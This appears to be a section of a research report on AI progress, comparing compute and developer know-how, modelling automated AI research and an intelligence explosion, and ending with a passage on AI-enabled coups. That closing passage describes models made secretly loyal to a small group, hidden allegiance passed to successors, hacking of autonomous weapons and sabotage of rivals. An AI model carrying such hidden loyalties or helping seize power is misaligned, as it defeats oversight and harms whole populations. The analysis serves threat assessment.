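In the convergence models in the previous section, all developers share better algorithms and benefit from them equally. Two studies from MIT give reasons to doubt this. A statistical comparison of 809 existing models suggests that some developers get far more out of the same compute than others. Training experiments on very small models suggest that the most important algorithms save large developers much more compute than they save small ones.

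### Dividing up benchmark scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores and training compute for models released between October 2022 and March 2025. By "secret sauce" they mean anything that lets one developer consistently outperform others with the same compute, such as private datasets, fine-tuning methods or good engineering. Their main benchmark is MMLU-Pro, with scores adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. They fit the following equation, in which y is a model's score and C its training compute:

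ln(y/(1−y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The left side of the equation is the log-odds of a correct answer, because scores flatten out near 0 and 100 per cent. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, enough to take a model from 50 per cent to 69 per cent. The period term measures improvements that reached the whole field, and the developer term measures each company's own know-how. The remainder is specific to each model.

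Any of these terms can be converted into compute. At equal compute, models from the last nine months of the data scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first year. To match them, a developer in the first year would have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute. By the same conversion, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 61 times as efficiently. Within a single company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

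Mertens and colleagues estimate how much each factor matters overall by adding the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improves the fit. Compute explains 32 per cent of the differences between all 809 models and 45 per cent among ten major developers. The developer's identity explains 14 to 18 per cent, and shared progress only a few per cent. Nearly half of the variation in the full sample remains unexplained.

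The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI matter most but are the least certain. These companies appear roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but the standard errors are almost as large as the effects, so the true advantage could be zero. The estimated 7.5-fold gain from shared progress is also fragile. All of it had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. Among the major developers alone, the gain shrinks to 2.2-fold and is not statistically significant.

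Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a similar plateau with a different method and a larger, overlapping set of models. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models exceed, then checked whether newer models exceeded that limit. On MMLU-Pro they mostly did not between mid-2024 and March 2025, but on hard mathematics problems the limit kept rising. They also found that models that have only been pre-trained already score close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, where most of the improvement comes from later training. A study based on MMLU-Pro may therefore understate the value of know-how. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a mathematics benchmark, shared progress rose to 11-fold and the spread between models from the same company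 to 186-fold.

### The best models and the smallest ones

Mertens and colleagues then compare the best model of the first year with the best at the end, and do the same for the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15 per cent. The contributions in this table are in log-odds and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
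| First and last model | Meta's Llama 2 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2, Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
| Scores | 30.2%, 84.6% | 16.6%, 18.0% |
| Change in training compute | 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Contribution of individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

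Additional compute was enough to explain the entire improvement at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, which is the basis for their headline figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Among small models, know-how made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, with shared methods and developers' own methods contributing about equally. A 61-fold efficiency advantage is very large for a small model's developer, but it cannot replace a 5,000-fold increase in compute.

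The study of 809 language models concludes that no firm or country is likely to stay in front without superior access to compute. The evidence supports this more clearly for outsiders than for the leaders. The factor of 5,000 separates two models released well over a year apart, not two rivals at the same moment. If two companies can both afford a frontier model and one has twice the other's compute, a threefold advantage in know-how is enough to put the other ahead. Know-how may therefore determine which company leads among those with enough compute to compete at the frontier.

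The attribution to compute also depends on some weak numbers. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues use an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If that estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1. Extra compute also seems to improve large models less than small ones. For the half of the major developers' models trained with the most compute, a tenfold increase raises the log-odds by only 0.467. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase in compute explains about two-thirds of the improvement at the frontier.

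As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, which made DeepSeek's V3 the best model at the end of the period. They again found that compute was the main cause of progress, but they appear to have greatly overestimated V3's compute. Their formula multiplies a model's parameters by its training tokens and by six. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but their figure of 10^25.8 operations matches the full 671 billion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's report that training took 2.788 million chip-hours. To perform 10^25.8 operations in that time, each chip would have had to run at about three times its maximum speed.

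If we count only the parameters V3 uses for each token, its training took about 10^24.5 operations. With the same slope as before, compute then explains about 0.5 points of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to V3, compared with the 1.5 points Mertens and colleagues attributed to it. Most of V3's improvement would come from know-how, which fits Goldstein and Salib's argument that a capable follower can get close to the frontier for much less than the leaders spent.

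Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a more general problem with such regressions. Developers choose how much compute to buy after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If those with the best methods buy the most compute, a regression will attribute some of the gains from methods to compute. If good methods lead developers to buy less, it will overstate the contribution of methods. Whitfill simulated data in which methods improved by 45 per cent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 per cent when good methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93 per cent when they went with less (−0.5). The developer terms used by Mertens and colleagues remove part of this problem, but not the bias that arises when a company puts more compute into its own most promising designs.

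### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, avoided this problem by running experiments. They wanted to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They swapped out one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

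The compute savings were small. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and moving it from after each layer to before it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of representing word order by a factor of 1.44. The choice of schedule for the size of the weight adjustments made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

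These savings also did not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times expected from the separate results. They suggest this may be like putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines had improved. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, such as better data, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

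### Transformers and LSTMs at different sizes

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they varied the size of the models. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer can instead look back at all the earlier tokens directly. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

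Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

To halve the reducible part of the loss, a Transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute and an LSTM about 31,000 times. Both figures are far higher than the 90-fold increase in the previous section because the exponent depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. The Transformer's advantage, which is the ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute C a Transformer needs for the same loss, therefore grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies this ratio by 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017, when Google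 researchers introduced the Transformer.

The paper describes this as increasing returns to scale, but only the saving from switching to a Transformer grows with scale. More compute still brings diminishing improvements in loss for both types of network, though they diminish more slowly for the Transformer.

The correction of a mistake about how to use compute also favoured large developers. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into larger models and little into more training text. In 2022 a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and training text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute wasted by following the older advice. At 10^18 operations, the waste is about 7 per cent. At their 2023 reference budget of 1.3 × 10^22, a developer following the older advice needed 3.7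 times as much compute as necessary, and at 10^24 it would need about 18 times as much.

At the 2023 budget, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction a 3.7-fold gain, and all the other changes included a 2.6-fold gain, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes depend on scale, and they account for 88 per cent of the combined gain in logarithmic terms. At a budget of 10^16 operations, the gain over a similar period is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would bring in ten years.

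Better algorithms have therefore helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones, even though anyone could read the papers that described the algorithms. A 20-fold gain over ten years is about 1.35-fold a year, while the convergence models assume 2.8-fold a year for every developer. The 1.35-fold rate is close to one case in the previous section, where secrecy limited the smaller developer to 1.5-fold a year. That developer took nearly twice as long to catch up as it would have without secrecy.

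The data from Mertens and colleagues may show the same pattern. If one splits the major developers' models by compute and applies their conversion, shared progress was worth about 51-fold for the larger half and 1.7-fold for the smaller half. But with 61 models in each half, the difference could easily be due to chance. When Mertens and colleagues tested directly whether the benefit of additional compute had grown over time, the estimates pointed in that direction but were not statistically significant. In experiments with small GPT-style models, Sanderson and colleagues found that some improvements helped at both sizes they tried, while others made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one.

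The exact totals deserve little confidence. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, the experiments stop at about 10^18 operations, and the conclusions about frontier models rely on extending the curves by up to five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gave 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the revised paper. The share of the gain that depends on scale is a more reliable result, because it was close to 90 per cent in both versions.

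The comparison also uses pre-Transformer LSTM designs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM reaches a lower loss than Transformers with the same compute. The older LSTMs may therefore do worse at scale partly because researchers spent years improving Transformers instead.

### How fast small models improve

The two MIT studies seem to contradict each other about small models. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold among major developers in roughly two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Gundlach and colleagues found only about a 20-fold gain in a decade for the smallest models.

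This is partly because the studies cover different periods. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction had both happened by October 2022, when the 809-model dataset begins. Gundlach and colleagues use an LSTM from 2012 as their baseline and stop in 2023, so they miss most of the period in which Mertens and colleagues saw small models improve.

The two studies also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measure how well a model predicts ordinary web text, and they keep the training data fixed. Mertens and colleagues measure test scores and count better data as know-how. A developer who trains a small model on textbooks and worked exercises may raise its test score substantially without improving the algorithm. Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, and estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used for the larger model.

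Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of data and algorithms by training small models on combinations of training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both switches cut it by a factor of about 15, again much less than the product of the two factors. This is strong evidence that data matters more than algorithms at this size, but a 15-fold gain in six years is well short of a 50-fold gain in two.

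Mertens and colleagues compare record-holders, which probably explains some of the rest. The smallest model to pass a threshold is an extreme case, and as developers release more models, one is likely to set a new record even if typical models don't improve. The threshold is also low. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten possible answers, so an adjusted score of 15 per cent means getting about 24 per cent of them right, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. The 8,000-fold figure is particularly hard to interpret because the paper mentions it without showing the underlying results.

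*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a more typical figure. Nanochat, a small model that anyone can train for about $73, matches GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes, who says he is not an expert on the subject, guesses that this 600-fold fall comes from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better data (8), better learning algorithms (5), and software tuned to the hardware (2.5). Without cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

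Know-how about data may also favour small developers, unlike the Transformer. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of training text matters less for large models because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a paper which found that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data at all. If this is right, small developers have gained most from better data and large developers most from better architectures. Ho and colleagues, whose index of model capabilities appeared in the previous section, had to assume that progress was equally fast at every scale because they lacked the data to test it.

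### Finding methods that only work at scale

Large developers may also be better placed to discover new methods. An algorithm that helps only large models looks mediocre or even harmful in a small experiment, so a laboratory that can afford only small experiments may abandon it. Such a laboratory may also pursue methods that don't work at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

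Forethought adds that more compute makes such methods easier to notice. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so a company that had missed the idea would soon find it. The essay also argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much depends on scale. They count mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold reduction in compute, but two other papers put the reduction at 7-fold with 10^22 operations and 20-fold with 10^20, and both found that it grows with compute.

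If algorithms improve more slowly at small scale, legal limits on training compute will stay effective for longer than the calculation in the previous section suggests. Forethought used an earlier version of the MIT results to calculate that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute kept growing, but only 155 times more efficient for a developer who stayed at 10^18 operations. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, a one-time change.

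None of this evidence covers reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten because they had no data on how much compute such models use while reasoning. When they included them, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which it considers easier to explain by better data than by scale.

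Reinforcement learning may also favour large developers. Training can reinforce a solution only if the model sometimes finds it, and Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has yet published a curve for reinforcement learning like the one for Transformers and LSTMs, which would show how much more a large developer gains from it than a small one.

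## Automated AI research

The previous sections treated compute and know-how as separate advantages. AI models that can do research would make these advantages less separate, because a developer could use its chips to produce know-how. A company with ten times its rival's compute could run ten times as many artificial researchers, and it could keep their findings secret.

### The feedback loop

AI research includes designing models, preparing training data, writing code and running experiments to find out which ideas help. When AI models do this work, each generation helps to build the next:

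1. A developer trains a model and runs many copies of it as researchers, which takes inference compute.
2. The copies propose changes and test them, often by training smaller models and measuring the results. This takes experimental compute, a third use of chips alongside inference and the final training run.
3. The developer builds the successful changes into its next model, which is more capable, cheaper to run, or both.
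4. The new model takes over the research. The same chips now support better researchers or more of them, so the next round can go faster.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" for a version of this loop that compresses years of progress into months or less. It focuses on software because a company can start using a better model almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

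They also estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of human researchers.

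The estimate assumes that a model as good as a top human researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all its inference compute for research, leaving none for customers, but even 5 per cent would be enough to run a million automated researchers. On the same assumptions, a start-up with a ten-thousandth of OpenAI's compute could run 2,000. That is a large research staff for a start-up, but OpenAI could still run 10,000 times as many.

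Experiments already use far more compute than the training runs that produce finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The share of compute used by automated researchers is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

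### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

A million artificial researchers would achieve little if most of them were waiting for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is. They describe the improvement of algorithms with the equation

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is thinking work, whether people or AI models do it. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant. F combines the two inputs into total research effort:

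F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the relative weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ per cent. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

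Suppose that researchers and compute have equal weight and a company gets 1,000 times as many researchers but no more compute. Its research effort rises 330-fold if σ is 2.58, 32-fold if σ is 1, and only twofold if σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, effort doesn't rise at all, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labor, from 27 firm-year observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how each firm's ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of 2.58 suggests that cognitive labor could replace a good deal of compute.

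They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a firm could run, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Firms shifted their spending towards compute throughout the period. If they wanted calculations, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as firms do when they can substitute it for labour. If they wanted frontier-sized experiments, they were spending a larger share on something that had become more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they could not replace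 it with labour.

The data cannot show which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every firm and year. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant. But a constant ratio also means that every firm could afford the same number of frontier experiments every year, which is one of the two inputs in the second model. The second model's estimate therefore depends on how little the firms' headcounts responded to relative prices after adjusting for training compute. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed and say that only more data can resolve the question.

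### A small actor with a good model

Under either estimate, an actor with a good model but little compute is at a disadvantage, because it needs chips for its artificial researchers as well as its experiments. If it has a thousandth of the leader's compute and divides it in the same way, it can run a thousandth as many experiments and researchers. Because F has constant returns to scale, the actor's research effort is also a thousandth of the leader's, whatever the value of σ.

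The elasticity σ determines how much a small actor gains if it finds a way to run its model on a tenth of the compute, and so gets ten times as many researchers. With equal weights on researchers and compute, its research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is zero. The higher estimate therefore lets small actors gain more from ingenuity, but it also makes a runaway lead possible, since the leader's researchers could keep improving algorithms without more chips. If σ is close to zero, the leader's research can speed up only as fast as it acquires compute, unless discoveries make further discoveries easier (φ above 1). Whitfill and Wu consider φ above 1 unlikely, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion. With σ near zero, small actors would be safer from a sudden leap by the leader, but their small share of the world's chips would still limit their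 research.

Some research is possible on a small budget in either case. A laboratory that only wants better small models can test them at full size. It is less likely to find methods that work only at large scale, which account for most algorithmic progress at the frontier (see the previous section).

Good judgement can also reduce the need for frontier-sized experiments. If a laboratory can reliably predict how an idea will work at full size from a test a thousand times smaller, it can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would need. AI models seem to be getting better at this kind of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making AI research decisions 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

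If better decisions also reduce the number of experiments needed in frontier-sized research, they weaken the case for a severe compute bottleneck. But they do not clearly favour small laboratories, because anyone with access to the model can save compute this way. A company with a hundred times as many chips can still run a hundred times as many experiments.

### Returns to research effort

Even with enough compute, research may slow down because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Economists compare this difficulty with the growth of the research workforce through a quantity r, the returns to research effort. In the version that Chan and colleagues use,

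dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × L^λ, and r = λ/β

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A, because better software supports more or better researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it gradually fades.

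Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It does not measure returns to scale as the opening section defined them, because only the research workforce grows while compute stays fixed.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which suggests that progress would accelerate. But the 90 per cent credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the third excludes values below 1.

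The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting paper authors, and compute was growing rapidly during the period they studied, so they may have credited researchers with gains that needed more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although some discoveries may be beyond any number of ordinary researchers.

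Chan and colleagues use the average of the central estimates to calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. In that average, λ is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Whitfill and Wu cap λ at 1, as does Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The table shows the same calculation with λ = 1, still assuming that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months.

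| r | Doublings of software quality needed for a tenfold acceleration | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 51 | 7.6 years |
| 1.2 | 20 | 3.1 years |
| 1.39 (average) | 12 | 1.9 years |
| 1.9 | 7 | 1.2 years |

The average still gives less than two years, so the conclusion does not depend on the unusual value of λ. But an r only slightly above 1 would hardly count as an explosion. Fifty-one doublings amount to a two-quadrillion-fold improvement in software, and progress would probably reach a physical limit long before that.

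Suppose two developers start with the same software and keep their discoveries secret, but one has twice as much compute. If r is 1 or more, the ratio between the quality of their software grows without limit. With r = 0.8 and λ = 1, progress slows for both, but the larger developer's software is about nine times as good as the other's after five years and eventually levels off at 16 times as good. More compute thus brings a disproportionate advantage even without an explosion. This simple calculation leaves out leaks and experimental bottlenecks, either of which would shrink the gap.

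### How strong the loop is now

AI already does much of the work inside frontier companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

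Having AI write most of the code does not make research proportionally faster. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes instant, the project finishes at most twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. According to Google's October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AI agents write most of the company's production code and fix bugs, but people still have to review every change before it is added.

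However, 凤凰网 also reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a discussion about Argon that development was speeding up and that models had begun to help build their successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* in an interview published on 29 November that this help was a major factor in the quality of recent models and the speed of their release (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

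However, more frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster growth in capability. As discoveries become harder, AI may be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress on its old trend. Both men also have an incentive to be optimistic. The Next Web reports that DeepMind's strategy chief has presented self-improvement as the payoff for spending on data centres, and that Google's parent company expects to invest up to $205 billion in 2026.

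Benchmark results are inconclusive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had moved to a faster trend.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help researchers before the loop could sustain an acceleration by itself. They measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the index by Ho and colleagues that combines 38 benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

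(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms)

They set the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, or about seven points per tripling. The product exceeds 1 if an additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

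To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have reported becoming four times as productive with AI, which is a gain of 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would be only 4 per cent per point. They also warn that the gain per point has probably been rising, so their result describes the average since early 2025 rather than what the newest models can do.

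Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of inference compute produces on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly, because capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks, while efficiency gains alone leave the tasks that still need people to limit the pace of research. His central estimates are returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

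In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model omits experimental compute, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. The cost of running a model of a given quality would then largely determine how far the loop can go, and reductions in that cost would also help small actors if the methods spread.

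The model also helps interpret the figure from Anthropic. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest, research output cannot exceed (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could produce alone, however much inference compute the company has. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The limit is a little over twice human output when α is 26 per cent, about six times at 50 per cent, and about 370 times at 90 per cent. Most of the gain would come when automation is nearly complete, so today's modest effects are weak evidence that later ones will be modest too.

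### From a research lead to power over others

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a lead in AI research could become political power. Even dictators depend on soldiers to carry out their orders and civil servants to run the state, and these people can refuse. A ruler with AI systems that could replace them would no longer need their consent, and a small group that gained such systems before anyone else might be able to seize a state.

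In this argument, the first project to automate AI research pulls away from its competitors, and its models soon surpass human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking at around the same time. The project may keep its strongest models for internal use. With a large enough lead, it could also buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its rivals or sabotage them.

Access then narrows within the project. Today a company has to let many employees use its best models because those employees are building the next ones. Once models do that work, the company could replace most of its researchers, and executives or government officials could keep the strongest systems to themselves, citing security. They could also tell the models doing the research to make the next generation secretly loyal to them. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until systems with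 a hidden allegiance were running parts of the government or the army.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways to turn exclusive access to advanced AI into control of a country. A group could develop weapons without human staff who might expose the plan, or hack autonomous weapons the army already uses. It could also ask its models for advice on propaganda and on weaknesses in the constitution. It might not have to defeat the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out.

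Chan and colleagues extend the argument to relations between states. They write that existing checks work "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state with a modest lead in military research might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, particularly in cyberspace. Rivals who feared this might attack or threaten to attack first, so the prospect of a research lead could cause a conflict before anyone had gained much from it.

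A lag behind the leader matters more as progress speeds up. If progress were ten times faster than today, a rival six months behind would be missing the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace. A lag that customers barely notice now could then leave one army with no defence against another.

The weakest step in the argument may be the move from better AI research to superiority in everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, because a computer can check whether code runs faster or a proof is correct but not whether a political strategy is wise. A company could therefore have AI systems that are excellent at research but only average at advising on how to take over a government. Hacking is an exception because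 it is easy to check whether a break-in has worked. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider it one of the most dangerous routes to power.

### Bottlenecks and physical delays

Diminishing returns could end an acceleration soon after it starts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model-building while another part stays the same. If each part accounts for half of the cost, eliminating the first part's cost only halves the total. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A spurt could still be very valuable to the developer that achieved it, but competitors would have time to catch up before another began.

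Other steps take time however many researchers a company has. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, and an AI researcher cannot measure how well the next model works until it exists. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues say that direct evidence is lacking on how much such delays would slow the loop.

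The delays are longer outside the laboratory. New weapons need materials, factories and tests, even if their designs are superhuman. Chan and colleagues concede that, for these reasons, even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much. This is a good reason to worry less about a secret army, but a weaker reason to worry less about hacking, because an attacker who takes over existing weapons does not have to build any. Hacking of this kind depends on armies having deployed many autonomous weapons, which governments can decide not to do.

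Governments can also slow the loop by restricting the data centres it runs on. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Millions of automated researchers need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide from a government, although one that is trying to get ahead in AI may prefer to protect them.

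### Leaks, imitation and rival laboratories

A company may not be able to keep its discoveries to itself. Many improvements in AI are easy to copy once they are known to work, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several other leading researchers left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to automate machine-learning research. If thinking can replace experiments, such a company could do important work with much less compute than Google has. Otherwise, it would have to raise a lot of money for chips or work on smaller problems.

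However, automation could make leaks rarer. A discovery is hard to keep secret when a thousand employees know about it. If AI systems do the research and a company needs only ten people to supervise them, far fewer people could take the discovery to a competitor. Competitors can still study the company's products, but they can't learn from a model that it never releases. Even a competitor that obtains a new method may be unable to use it fully, because many of the best methods are useful only with large amounts of compute.

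Several laboratories are close to the frontier and are automating their research at about the same time. This makes a monopoly less likely but does not guarantee that they will stay close. Suppose two companies have equal compute and share nothing, one is three months behind the other, and both follow Chan and colleagues' equation with its central values. When they fully automate their research, the leader's software is about 1.5 times as good as its rival's. When the leader reaches ten times today's pace, about 17 months later, its software is 11 times as good, although the rival is still only three months behind.

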